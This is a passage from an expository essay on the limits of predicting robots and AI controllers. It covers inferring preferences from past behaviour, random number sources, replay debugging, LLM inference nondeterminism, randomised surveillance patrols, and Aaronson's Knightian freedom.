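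By Theorem 1, the AI is weakly predictable if and only if one decision's lowest value is above another's highest value. The observer can then rule out the second decision. If one decision's lowest value is above the highest values of all the others, the AI is strongly predictable.

If the AI has no information about the individual case, *q* equals *p*, and the limits become *mp* and *mp* + 1 − *p*. In a share *p* of the cases, *Z* already had the value *z*, so fixing it at *z* changes nothing and the statistics show the average outcome. In the other cases, *Z* had a different value, and nobody has seen what fixing it at *z* would do. One model that fits the statistics may predict the worst outcome, 0, in all those cases, while another may predict the best outcome, 1. The gap between the limits is therefore 1 − *p*, so forecasts are better if the new situation was common in training.

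### Two models of the same patients

Bellot and colleagues illustrate the problem with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. *Y* is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise, and *Z*, also 0 or 1, is the patient's blood pressure. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can observe a patient's type. The AI is then used for patients who take a second drug that fixes *Z* at 1.

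The table shows which treatments work for each type. The last two columns give two internal models' predictions for patients on the second drug.

| Patient type | *Z* in training | Works in training | Works if *Z* is fixed at 1, model A | Works if *Z* is fixed at 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Only 1 | Only 1 | Only 1 |
| 2 | 0 | Only 1 | Neither | Only 0 |
| 3 | 0 | Only 0 | Only 1 | Only 0 |
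| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | Only 1 | Only 0 |
| **Recovery with treatment 0** | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| **Recovery with treatment 1** | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit the training statistics perfectly, and in training both favour treatment 1. They agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1, but disagree about the other three types, which nobody has seen with that blood pressure. So an AI with model A will give treatment 1 to patients on the second drug, while an AI with model B will give them treatment 0.

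Theorem 1 confirms that the observer can't rule out either treatment. In training, 40% of patients had a blood pressure of 1, so *p* is 0.4. Treatment 1 worked for all of them (*m* = 1), so its expected outcome after the change is between 0.4 and 1. Treatment 0 worked for half of them (*m* = 0.5), so its expected outcome is between 0.2 and 0.8, which overlaps with the range for treatment 1.

The result would be different if the second drug produced a more familiar situation. Suppose that 90% of the training patients had a blood pressure of 1 and the treatments worked as often for them as before. Treatment 1 would have an expected outcome of at least 0.9, and treatment 0 of at most 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55, so the observer could be certain that the AI would choose treatment 1. With these success rates, the observer can be certain whenever more than two thirds of the training patients have a blood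 pressure of 1.

### Weaker assumptions and other changes

Real observers know less than the one in Theorem 1. In the original example, the lower bound on the preference gap in favour of treatment 1 was 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. This bound falls to −0.55 if the AI's model may differ from the true probabilities by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance. It falls to −0.64 if the AI is really pursuing a substitute for recovery that is present in at least 90% of recovered patients. If the observer knows nothing about how the substitute relates to recovery, the bound is −1, and past behaviour gives no information about the choice. Bellot and colleagues also allow for an AI that notices only large differences between decisions. The observer can then rule out a decision only if another is better by a large enough margin.

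Prediction also depends on how much the observer knows about the change. If the observer knows only that something about *Z* will be different, but not what, they can't rule out any decision, whatever the AI did in training. The observer can predict better if the AI's model is also correct for other environments, such as experiments that fixed some of the same variables, because each such environment can exclude some of the models that fitted before.

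### A limit for those who only watch

No number of additional records of the same kind would help the observer in the medical example choose between the two models, because both give the same probabilities for everything that happens in training. This differs from chaos, where a better measurement of the starting state always extends the forecast.

But this unpredictability is practical rather than in principle, because the limit applies only to a predictor who has nothing except the AI's past behaviour. The AI has one particular model, and Bellot and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to the observer's lack of information about the AI's internal mechanisms. They show that even partial knowledge of how the variables influence each other can narrow the range of possible preferences. Someone who can inspect the controller may be able to tell which model it uses, although this can be hard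 with a neural network. Someone with a copy of the controller can give it the data of a patient on the second drug and see what it does.

The definitions are also strict, because an observer may rule out a decision only if every model that fits the evidence excludes it. In practice, some of these models may be much more likely than others. If engineers trained 100 medical AIs in the same way and 90 of them gave treatment 1 to patients on the second drug, an observer could reasonably assign a probability of about 90% to the next one doing the same.

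In another respect, the theorem makes the observer's task easier, because it assumes that the AI reliably chooses the best option according to its model. Goals and expectations are harder to infer from an agent that makes systematic mistakes.

The porter can find out how the delivery robot predicts delays by watching it at noon on the first day of the new lunch hour. The engineer can find out a day earlier by giving a copy of the controller a scan of an empty corridor and setting its clock to noon.

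## Randomness inside and around robots

Running a copy of a controller predicts the original only if both do the same thing when given the same inputs. In practice they may not, because some programs use random numbers, some computers add the same numbers in a different order each time, and two scans of an empty corridor are never quite identical. To find out which of these differences come from genuine chance, we can ask whether a predictor could remove them if it could read everything in the robot's memory and measure anything the laws of physics allow.

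### Random numbers from a program

Suppose the delivery robot draws a random number whenever two corridors look equally fast. Most programs get such numbers from a pseudo-random number generator, which calculates a long sequence from a starting number called the seed. A toy generator might multiply the last number by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. With the seed 7, its first six numbers are 6, 1, 8, 11, 10 and 5. If the robot turns left when the number is below 8 and right otherwise, its turns are left, left, right, right, right, left.

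These turns look irregular, but anyone who knows the rule and the seed can predict them all. Real generators have far longer sequences, and it can be very hard to work out the seed from the outputs. But a predictor with full access can read the seed from memory, so these sequences are unpredictable only in practice.

### Random numbers from physics

A robot can also get random numbers from a physical process. In *Quantum random number generation on a mobile phone*, Sanguinetti, Martin and colleagues (2014) did this with the camera of a Nokia N9 and a small lamp. Most light sources emit photons at random times, so the number of photons that reach a pixel varies from one exposure to the next. In the phone, the average was 410, which gives a standard deviation of about 20 (the square root of 410).

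The camera's electronics also add noise, equivalent to about 3 photons. A single reading doesn't show how much of the variation comes from each source. Sanguinetti and colleagues therefore assumed that an adversary knows the electronic noise exactly, and counted only the quantum part as random. This left 6.4 bits of randomness in each 10-bit reading. They then condensed the readings into a shorter string of almost perfectly random bits.

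Full access does not help predict the quantum part. On the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, nothing about the lamp or the camera determines the next count. Some interpretations are deterministic, but in the best known of them, Bohmian mechanics, the outcome depends on particle positions that nobody can know precisely enough beforehand. Either way, a physically possible predictor can give only the odds, so this is chance unpredictability.

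*Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (2024) describes a public service that extracts random bits from quantum correlations between separated measurements. These correlations are evidence that nobody could have known the results in advance, even if the equipment doesn't work as its manufacturer says.

Thermal noise, which comes from the constant motion of atoms and electrons, is harder to classify. In classical physics, a predictor that knew the position and velocity of every particle could calculate it. But Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, estimate that in air and water it takes less than one collision for quantum uncertainty to affect which molecules collide. If they are right, even a predictor with full access could not calculate the thermal noise in such fluids.

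### Timing and rounding

A program can also behave differently from run to run without using random numbers. Modern computers divide work among several processors and switch rapidly between tasks. The order in which the tasks finish can change the result.

Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, measured how much repeated runs of the same scene differ in CARLA, a simulator for testing self-driving cars. They simulated six scenes at a road junction 1,000 times each. With only pedestrians in the scene, positions varied by less than a billionth of a millimetre. When a car hit a pedestrian, positions varied by up to 59 cm. The variation stayed below 1 cm in every scene if the computer was at most 75% busy and the run ended at the first collision.

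Such differences can be rare. In an earlier trial, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost exactly, while the other three were off by more than about 10 cm. An engineer who stopped after 100 runs would have had a 74% chance of seeing no such difference.

Chance and colleagues point out that rounding errors, which people often blame for variation, are repeatable. A computer that does the same sum in the same order makes the same error every time. Rounding causes variation only if something else changes the order. A predictor that knows the order can calculate the result exactly, so this variation, too, is unpredictable only in practice.

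### The replay test

Engineers can check whether they have found everything that influences a controller by replaying a run:

1. Save the controller's program, memory and seeds.
2. Let the robot work, and record everything that enters the controller from then on, including sensor readings, messages, clock times and hardware random numbers. Also record when the processor switches between tasks.
3. Restore the saved state on a copy and feed it the recording.
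4. Compare the copy's commands with the robot's.

O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues built a widely used tool on this principle, described in *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (2017). It helps programmers find bugs in software such as the Firefox browser, and it works because, in their words, "CPUs are mostly deterministic". The tool runs one thread (a strand of a program) at a time and records when each switch happens, because the same threads can give a different result if the switches happen at different moments.

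The method also works on robots. In *Replay Debugging of Complex Real-Time Systems* (2003), Sundmark, Thane and colleagues applied it to the controller of an ABB industrial robot, which had about 2.5 million lines of code and 70 tasks. They recorded messages between tasks, feedback from the robot's movements and every task switch. They also recorded the internal state of the three busiest tasks, which accounted for more than 96% of the data flow.

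If the copy's commands match the robot's, the recorded data were enough to determine what the robot did. A match over a long run is unlikely to be luck. For example, if an unrecorded coin toss had decided each of 100 turns, the copy would have had a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of matching them all. If the commands differ, the recording is missing something that affected them, which may be a quantum event but may also be a task switch that nobody logged.

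A successful replay shows that the controller added nothing unpredictable of its own to its inputs. The inputs themselves may still have been unpredictable, and the recording of them only exists afterwards, so a successful replay does not show that anyone could have predicted the robot. Even a robot that chooses every turn with a quantum device passes the test, because the recording includes the device's outputs.

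### Language models at temperature zero

Some robots get their plans from language models, whose answers can vary even when the request stays the same. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a less probable one. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so the same request should always get the same answer, but in practice the answers often still vary.

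Horace He explains why in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). The order in which a graphics processor adds numbers can change, which changes how rounding errors add up. A common theory was that this happens because the processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, but He gives another reason. When he multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on such a processor, the results were identical down to the last bit.

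The order of additions can change the result because a computer rounds after each one. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits can get either 1,000 or 1,010 when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

A language model's server processes requests from many users in batches. To save time, the software splits up long sums differently depending on the batch size, so the rounding errors in one user's answer depend on how busy the server is. These errors are tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one ranks higher, and all later text then builds on a different token.

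He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 distinct answers, the most common of them 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

The fix was to rewrite the basic calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix also made the software slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first version of the fix. Further work cut that to 42 seconds.

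The developers of SGLang, another program for running language models, built on the same method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports up to 18 distinct answers in 50 trials without the fix, and only one in every test with it. The fix slowed the system by 34% on average. The developers also let users set a seed, which makes answers repeatable even at temperatures above zero, where the software deliberately picks tokens at random.

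*DiFR* (2025) notes that the fix guarantees identical results only on the same hardware and software, whereas real services often mix several kinds of processor. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for a repeatable answer could cut a server's total output by 56%, because all the other requests in the batch had to use the slower calculations too. These limits may be why people mostly use the fix for debugging and checking. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against removing the variation, saying that varied answers are a valuable part of how these models work.

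A robot can therefore seem random because of an engineering choice. If a robot with such a planner chose different routes on two identical mornings, an observer might think it was acting at random, but the difference would come from its makers' choice of a faster server. Even without the fix, a predictor that knew how the server had batched requests could reproduce the answer exactly. For an ordinary user, other users' requests are unknown inputs, like the visitors in the hospital corridor.

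### Noise in sensors, motors and surroundings

Software cannot make a wheel grip the floor in exactly the same way twice. *Let's Push Things Forward* (2019), a survey of robots that push objects, notes that pushes can turn out differently even when they are indistinguishable to the robot's sensors and motors. These differences may only reflect missing information, even though they look random.

Ma and Rodriguez (2018), in *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*, investigated an experiment in which a robot arm pushed a block 15 cm across a surface and dragged it back 2,000 times on each of four materials. The pushes were meant to be identical, but the block's paths spread out and sometimes formed separate clusters. Other researchers had modelled such variation as random.

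Ma and Rodriguez found that friction depended on the direction in which the block slid. Dragging the block back also left it at a slightly different angle each time. Once they accounted for the starting angle, their typical error in predicting how far the block would turn fell from 4.53 to 1.14 degrees on polyurethane and from 4.74 to 2.07 degrees on plywood. On Delrin, a hard plastic, it stayed at 1.28 degrees.

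Ma and Rodriguez attribute the remaining variation to wear and uneven surfaces, which a better-informed predictor could also measure. Much of the noise around robots is probably unpredictable only because its causes haven't been measured. But some would remain unpredictable even with better measurements, because the photon noise that Sanguinetti and colleagues used is present in any ordinary camera image. When a pixel receives an average of 410 photons, its brightness varies by about 5% between two pictures of an unchanged corridor.

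### How small noise changes what a robot does

Most of this noise has no effect on a robot's actions. If the controller averages 10,000 such pixels, the 5% variation shrinks to 0.05%. And if the left corridor is five seconds faster than the right one, the robot will turn left despite the noise.

Noise can change a robot's decision when two options score almost equally. Suppose the controller estimates 20.00 seconds for the left corridor and 20.01 for the right, and noise can shift either estimate by 0.05 seconds. The noise then determines which way the robot turns, and within a few seconds the robot is in a different corridor among different people. In the same way, a rounding error changed a language model's answer about Feynman's birthplace from "Queens, New York" to "New York City".

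Chaotic motion can amplify noise even without a decision. Albrecht and Phillips calculated how quickly this happens when round objects bounce off one another. If the objects have radius *r* and travel a distance *l* between collisions, each collision multiplies an error in their aim by about

1 + 2*l*/*r*

Quantum mechanics sets a minimum for the initial error, because an object cannot have an exact position and an exact speed at the same time. One example is a bumper car, which is about as large and heavy as some robots. The car weighs 150 kg, has a radius of 1 metre, and moves 2 metres between collisions at half a metre per second. The minimum error in its position is 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, about 500 times smaller than a proton, and each collision multiplies the error by 5. After 25 collisions, or 100 seconds, the error is about a metre, and nobody could have predicted which car it would hit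 next. Billiard balls become this unpredictable after eight collisions.

We can make a similar estimate for the robot that Nehmzow and Walker drove around an arena like a billiard ball. Its Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which small errors grow, was about 0.3 per second. If errors grew at that rate from the bumper car's minimum error, they would reach 50 cm after about 132 seconds. Quantum mechanics rules out the more precise measurements needed to extend the forecast beyond that.

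Chaos and quantum noise together can make a robot's path unpredictable in principle, even though chaos alone cannot. The figures are rough, because Albrecht and Phillips modelled idealised objects that nobody steers, and no one has checked whether a real robot's errors grow at the same rate from such a tiny scale. Feedback can also keep such errors small, as it does when the delivery robot follows its line, although noise may still determine a close choice at the junction.

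### Robots that patrol at random

Some engineers make robots unpredictable on purpose. A security robot that visits four sites, A, B, C and D, in a fixed order is easy to evade. After leaving A, it always visits B, C and D before returning, so an intruder who needs only that much time at A can start as soon as the robot leaves and never be caught.

Duan and Bullo (2020), in *Markov Chain-Based Stochastic Strategies for Robotic Surveillance*, survey strategies in which a surveillance robot chooses its next site at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current site. Such a process is a Markov chain. The engineer can choose the probabilities so that the robot visits important sites more often in the long run. Among the chains with the desired visit frequencies, the engineer then looks for the one that is hardest to predict.

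Two measures of this are the entropy rate, which is the average uncertainty about which site the robot will visit next, and the return-time entropy, which is the uncertainty about when it will return to a site. Return-time entropy matters more to an intruder who hides at one site and can only time the gaps between visits.

If the four sites are equally important and equally far apart, and the robot may stay where it is, the best strategy is to choose each site with a probability of 25%. Someone who knows the robot's program and its whole history will still guess the next site correctly only 25% of the time. The intruder who needs as much time as three visits take now gets caught with a probability of 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%, and watching for a better moment doesn't help.

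Duan, George and Bullo (2018), in *Markov Chains with Maximum Return Time Entropy for Robotic Surveillance*, tested a patrol method that makes the time between a robot's visits to a place hard to predict. They used a map of 12 places in San Francisco, where a simulated robot visited places with more recorded crime more often. The return-time entropy, which measures how unpredictable the time between visits is, was about twice that of a patrol designed for speed (5.0 against 2.5), but the average time to get from one place to another rose from 24 to 64 minutes. A simulated intruder learned how long the robot usually stayed away and attacked at the best moment. The less predictable robot caught this intruder more often when the attack was fairly short.

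The mathematics assumes that the robot's choices are random, so the robot needs a source of randomness. If it uses a pseudo-random generator, an intruder who steals the seed can predict every visit. With a quantum device, even the engineer who built it can't predict visits with more than 25% accuracy.

### Are known odds enough?

One could object that the patrol robot is statistically predictable. Over 400 visits, the expected number at each site is 400 × 0.25 = 100. The standard deviation is √(400 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 9, so a site will get between 83 and 117 visits about 95% of the time. A manager can use this forecast to plan how often to restock or inspect each site.

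Robots can use such forecasts too. *A Probabilistic Data-Driven Model for Planar Pushing* (2017) trained a model to predict the most likely result of a push and how much the results will vary, then checked the model's predictions against pushes that a robot had repeated many times. A robot with this model can choose a push whose results vary little, even if it cannot predict any single result exactly.

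Stable odds also don't prove genuine chance. *From the universe to subsystems* (2016) describes a coin-tossing machine in a deterministic world. The machine's starting state fixes every toss, yet in almost all long series about half the tosses come up heads. A patrol robot's visit counts could likewise look the same whether it used a seeded generator or a quantum device.

The objection holds for totals and probabilities, which are all the manager needs. But the intruder needs to know where the robot will go next, and knowing the odds is not enough to predict that. The manager's forecast also depends on knowing the odds, which is easy here because an engineer chose them.

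## Unpredictability when even the odds are unknown

An engineer chose the patrol robot's odds, but nobody chose the odds that a visitor will step in front of the delivery robot this afternoon, or that the hospital will change its visiting hours next year. Frank Knight drew this distinction in 1921, using "risk" for cases where we know the probabilities and "uncertainty" for cases where we have no sound way to assign them.

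Aaronson illustrates the difference with two events. Almost any reasonable person would give a 50% probability that the last digit of the Dow Jones share index will be even three weeks from today. But reasonable people may never agree on the probability that humans will make contact with an extraterrestrial civilisation within 500 years.

He also imagines a program with a bug that appears only when the input is 3456. If the input comes from a generator that picks evenly among 10,000 numbers, the program will fail about once in 10,000 runs. If a user types the number, the programmer can't say how often the program will fail, because 3456 may be the only number this user cares about.

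Someone who doesn't know the odds may still know the range they fall in. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a game with two slot machines. Before every round, an unknown mechanism sets a new chance of winning for each machine, between 30% and 70% for the first and between 40% and 80% for the second. It may set these chances to the player's disadvantage. The player can't learn anything about the next round from a thousand past rounds, but a cautious player can still choose the second machine because its worst case is better.

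### Is a missing probability only ignorance?

Odds are often unknown only because someone lacks information that could be gathered. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Nobody can give reliable odds for the second urn until someone empties it and counts. Because counting would reveal the odds, *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) distinguishes such cases from Knightian uncertainty. According to *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025), people in machine learning use "Knightian uncertainty" for any uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge. That usage is too broad for deciding what is unpredictable in principle, because it includes the second urn.

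Some people go further and say that anyone who can't give a probability hasn't thought hard enough. They argue that if you claim to have no opinion about life on Mars, someone can offer you bets at different odds and work out your probability from the ones you accept. Aaronson replies that this works only if you have to take one side of every bet. The bets would also reveal only your own probability, and someone who reasons just as well from different starting assumptions may arrive at another.

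A more ambitious version of this objection relies on a universal predictor, which considers every program that might be producing a system's behaviour, gives shorter programs more weight, and updates the weights as it observes the system. If a program is producing the behaviour, the predictor will eventually do as well as someone who knew the program from the start, but it may first make about as many serious mistakes as the program has bits. Aaronson supposes that it takes 10¹⁴ bits to describe a brain. That is about 40,000 bits for every second of an 80-year life, so the predictor could keep making serious mistakes about a person until that person died.

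The universal predictor only watches from outside. A predictor that can open the system and read its program doesn't have to guess.

### Aaronson's definition

By Aaronson's standard, a system is predictable only if the best physically possible predictor can give trustworthy probabilities for its behavior without destroying it. Those probabilities must at least be well calibrated. For example, about 70% of the events that the predictor rates at 70% must happen.

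Calibration alone is too weak a test. If the delivery robot turns left on half of all trips, a forecaster who says "50%" every time is perfectly calibrated, even though a porter who knows about mealtimes can predict the turns much better. Aaronson therefore also requires the predictor to show that its probabilities do not merely reflect ignorance of something it could have measured.

His formal version is a contest with rules:

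1. The predictor studies the system for as long as it needs, using methods agreed beforehand. It may read a robot's memory, for example, but may not smash the robot and then correctly predict that it will lie still.
2. It receives a copy of the system's inputs, such as camera images, as they arrive.
3. It then has to state how likely each behaviour is, given whatever inputs arrive later.

A forecast's error is half the sum of the absolute differences between its probabilities and the true ones. If a robot has a 70% chance of turning left and a 30% chance of turning right, and the forecast is 68% and 32%, the error is ½(0.02 + 0.02) = 0.02. Aaronson calls a system mechanistic if some predictor could make this error as small as we like, with as small a chance of failure as we like. Otherwise, he says the system has Knightian freedom.

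Without the second rule, any machine that responds to a hidden signal would count as unpredictable, even a door that opens when someone in another room presses a button.

### The argument from copying

Could anything fail this test? Aaronson thinks a human brain might, for the following reasons:

1. Nobody can make an exact copy of an unknown quantum state.
2. Some quantum states around us may carry details from the early universe that nobody could know, even as probabilities. He calls these states "freebits".
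3. Chaos in a brain may amplify a freebit until it changes a decision.
4. In that case, no predictor could give reliable odds for the decision and leave the brain intact.

Physicists have proved that an unknown quantum state can't be copied, a result called the no-cloning theorem. The state of a qubit, the simplest quantum system, consists of two numbers, α and β, which are the weights of its possible readings, 0 and 1. A pair of identical qubits would have the weights α², αβ, αβ and β² for the readings 00, 01, 10 and 11. But quantum processes are linear, which means they can add and rescale α and β but can't multiply them together, so no process can turn one unknown qubit into two. Measuring the qubit first doesn't help, because this yields a single 0 or 1 and destroys the rest of the information.

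The theorem alone does not make any odds unknowable. Someone who knows how a qubit was prepared can prepare another the same way and calculate the odds for every measurement. In Aaronson's example, nobody can explain why the polarisation of a beam of light drifts until someone finds the light's source, a laser in the next room. A predictor could have worked out the odds by examining the laser, without touching the light. A freebit must have no such source. Its history has to lead back to the early universe without passing through anything that a predictor could have measured harmlessly.

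No one knows whether freebits exist. Aaronson's best candidate for carrying them is the cosmic microwave background, radiation that has been travelling since about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. A reader of Aaronson's blog objected that physicists understand the hot gas that emitted this radiation, so the gas plays the same role as the laser. Aaronson replied that this had worried him too, but he suspects that heat can scramble information without erasing it, as black holes seem to do. He would give up on the radiation if closer study ruled it out. He also asks whether people in a deep mine, where the radiation can't reach them, would become predictable.

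The claim about amplification is also unresolved. A neuron fires when channels in its membrane let in enough sodium ions, and the standard equations treat the channels' opening as random. Neuroscientists do not know whether quantum events or ordinary molecular jostling cause this randomness. Aaronson adds that the amplification would have to be fairly quick. A delay of ten seconds between the quantum event and the decision would be fine, but a year would be too long. The freebit must also have no other large effects, since a predictor could measure those instead.

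The argument combines one theorem with two conjectures. Aaronson says that he remains sceptical of it, and that no theory in physics requires Knightian uncertainty in the way that quantum mechanics requires chance. He says the idea would be wrong if people turned out to be as predictable as comets, or if every quantum state that could influence a brain had a source like the laser.

Another reader of the blog asked how anyone could tell a freebit from an ordinary random photon. No measurement of two photons from deep space would show which one was the freebit, because they differ only in their history. This means nobody could establish Knightian unpredictability just by watching how a robot or a person behaves, though freebits could still exist.

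### Copying a robot

The no-cloning theorem does not rule out an exact copy of a digital controller's memory. Each bit is a large-scale physical fact, such as whether a tiny cell holds an electric charge, so engineers can read it without changing it. Aaronson therefore counts digital computers as mechanistic, even those with a quantum random number generator, because a predictor can know the generator's odds.

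The robot's intelligence makes no difference. In an online discussion, *Scott Aaronson on free will*, a commenter named Wei points out that even if nobody can copy human minds, people may still build very similar minds that are easy to copy. Aaronson agrees that such a world is easy to imagine. If he is right about brains, a robot could match a person in conversation and skill and still be mechanistic.

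A copy of the program leaves out the robot's body. The motors and wheels produce noise that comes from the robot itself, not its surroundings, but this noise probably has stable odds. Aaronson makes this argument about the weather. Suppose a supercomputer, using the most precise measurements physics allows, calculates a 23% chance of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on a certain day next year. One more butterfly might decide whether the storm happens, but it would hardly change the 23%, which already averages over countless small disturbances. Similarly, a freebit that struck one of the robot's tyres would be lost among the random motions of all the other atoms.

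Aaronson thinks brains differ from the weather because a single neuron may be on the verge of firing, and whether it fires can affect the rest of a person's life. A robot's decision can be just as close when two corridors look equally fast, and one photon reaching its camera might then determine which it takes. But the camera turns the light into a number before the controller uses it, and the predictor receives a copy of that number. If the photon was a freebit, the unpredictability came from the light entering the camera.

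An analogue controller computes with continuously varying voltages, so no digital copy of it can be exact. A predictor can still measure the voltages more and more finely, and Aaronson knows of no convincing reason in classical physics why this would have to stop. Quantum noise would eventually limit the measurements, but if the probabilities of the noise are known, the result is only chance unpredictability.

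A controller with a quantum memory is the hardest case. Researchers have proposed quantum copy protection, in which the owner of a device can use it to perform a calculation but cannot make another device that does the same. The owner of a robot with such a controller could not copy the controller, but the manufacturer could by preparing the same quantum states again, so a predictor with the factory's records could still give the odds. For the robot to be Knightian in its own right, its memory would have to hold states that nobody had prepared, such as unmeasured radiation from the early universe, and those states would have to include freebits.

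### A program with a fly

Someone might try to get around this by making an animal part of the controller. Matthies, Schlonsak and colleagues (2024) did so in *FlyAI*, with a program that plays Gobang, a board game in which players try to get five pieces in a row. A fan blows air at a living fly in a transparent box, a camera tracks the fly's movement, and software turns the direction and length of that movement into a whole number from 0 to 49. This number affects how many moves ahead the program searches, from one to three, and whether it plays its highest-ranked move or a lower one.

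The program with the fly won 68% of 500 games against the original program. A version that used Python's pseudo-random numbers in the same two ways won 34%. Matthies and colleagues conclude that the fly made the program less predictable and more successful.

Their statistics, however, suggest that the fly was easier to predict than Python's generator would be for an opponent without the seed. They collected 1,050 numbers from the fly, so each of the 50 possible values should have come up about 21 times. The figures they report appear to describe these counts. For Python's generator, the counts have an average of 21 and a standard deviation of about 4, much as we would expect from an even spread. For the fly, the average is also 21, but the median is 4 and the standard deviation is about 31, so at least one value must have come up 52 times or more. Someone who always guessed that value would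 have been right about 5% of the time or more, compared with about 2% for evenly spread numbers. The program may have won more games simply because the fly's most frequent numbers produced stronger moves.

The fly could still be Knightian if freebits affect its brain, because uneven odds can also be unknowable. Aaronson considered almost the same set-up years earlier, with a gerbil whose movements break ties for an intelligent program. He said on his blog that he was willing to ascribe Knightian unpredictability even to a gerbil. But then the program would seem to gain a capacity for freedom when someone connects the gerbil and lose it when they disconnect it. He regards this as the most serious objection aimed specifically at his theory.

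He replies that the gerbil is part of the program's surroundings. Engineers can replace it with another gerbil or an ordinary random number generator, and the program stays the same. The same is true of the fly, and a predictor that receives a copy of the camera's images can calculate every move in the game. Bolting the box inside a robot would not matter, because the criterion is whether the source of noise can be exchanged without changing the rest.

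This reply leaves Aaronson's view of people open to a similar objection. If engineers could also replace the microscopic noise in a brain without changing how the person thinks, the noise would be no more a part of the person than the fly is of the program. He answers that memory and thought may depend on details so small that nobody could separate them from the noise, and that only neuroscience can settle this.

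### Corridors, battlefields and missing lists

We can test whether the robot itself is unpredictable by giving the predictor a copy of the robot's inputs. But to tell a nurse where the medicine will be in ten minutes, the predictor also has to predict the people in the corridor.

In a 2016 talk, *Unpredictable Outcomes in Unstructured Environments*, Darryn Reid of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group argued that no probability model can do this in general. By unstructured environments he means places that nobody controls for the robot's benefit, especially battlefields. Past data reveal the odds only under strict conditions, such as that the process producing the data stays the same. If the hospital opens a second entrance, last year's visitor counts become a poor guide to traffic in the corridor.

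The process must also be ergodic, which means one long record shows the same averages as many separate cases would. Suppose someone tosses a coin once and writes down that same result every day. After a million entries of "heads", a reader still could not tell that the chance of heads was 50%. When these conditions fail, Reid says, more data do not give more information, and a system may look regular for a long time before it does something new.

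Reid also argues, following the economist John Maynard Keynes, that assigning probabilities requires a list of what could happen, and that nobody can write that list in advance for open surroundings. Robots also cause some of the surprises they face, because opponents and other machines react to them. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that machine learning largely overlooks robustness to a "qualitatively unknown future". Engineers can train a system to label unfamiliar objects as "unknown", but according to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), this only partly covers cases in which a model completely fails to detect the gaps in its information.

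Reid mistakenly gives K-systems and Bernoulli systems, two classes of strongly chaotic systems, as examples of systems that are not ergodic. Mathematicians have proved that both are ergodic. A Bernoulli system is statistically like a series of dice rolls, so a long record reveals its odds. Reid's points about changing processes and missing lists don't depend on this example.

The main reply to Reid is that our models may be poor. Aaronson lists the climate, a country's economy and a flatworm as systems for which we have no complete model, and asks what grounds we could have for thinking that the uncertainty is in the system rather than in us. For example, the hospital's architect knew about the second entrance long before it opened. We may also lack a full list of possible events because we failed to imagine some of them. Nobody would think to include "a visitor rests a birthday cake on the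 robot", but a physically possible predictor could forecast where the visitor, the cake and the robot will be without naming the event.

Reid gives strong reasons to distrust the odds that engineers actually have, but he does not show that better odds are physically impossible. They would be impossible only if something in the robot's surroundings had the properties Aaronson conjectures for brains. Reid's advice is sound either way. He recommends first guarding against outcomes we could not accept, and only then taking chances whose losses we could tolerate. For example, a device that slows the delivery robot near people works whatever the odds are.

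### People are unpredictable too

One could object that none of this is unique to robots. Hospitals have always relied on porters without being able to predict exactly what they will do, and nobody thinks this makes porters mysterious.

People are fairly predictable. Aaronson wrote a simple program that asked users to press the G and H keys in any order they liked. It used patterns in the earlier presses to guess the next key, and was right about 70% of the time. He also describes a brain-scanning experiment in which researchers predicted which of two buttons a person would press, at least four seconds ahead, with about 60% accuracy. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time in both cases. But investors and intelligence analysts regularly fail to foresee what individuals or whole populations will do.

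The objection is right that a robot may be no harder to work with than a porter, and may even be easier to predict from day to day. But engineers can test a copy of the robot's controller in advance. Nobody can copy a porter's brain to test it this way, and nobody knows whether doing so is physically possible. So people's unpredictability is no evidence that robots are unpredictable in principle.

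Knightian unpredictability would not by itself make a robot free. Aaronson thinks free will requires it, but also requires that a choice be "willed by you", which he considers outside science. Many people disagree that free will requires Knightian unpredictability. They would call their choices free even if a computer in the next room had predicted every one, provided they had made the choices themselves. Chance contributes even less to freedom. If a robot takes its random numbers from radioactive atoms and someone replaces the atoms with a pseudo-random program, Aaronson doubts that anyone would say the robot had lost its free will.

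People affect how predictable robots are mainly because robots work among them. If freebits do affect human decisions, it might be physically impossible for any predictor to give the odds that a visitor will step into the corridor at a given moment. If a visitor did, the delivery robot would brake, and so would the copy of its controller, because both would receive the same scan.

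## Irrational behaviour and how it differs from emergent behaviour

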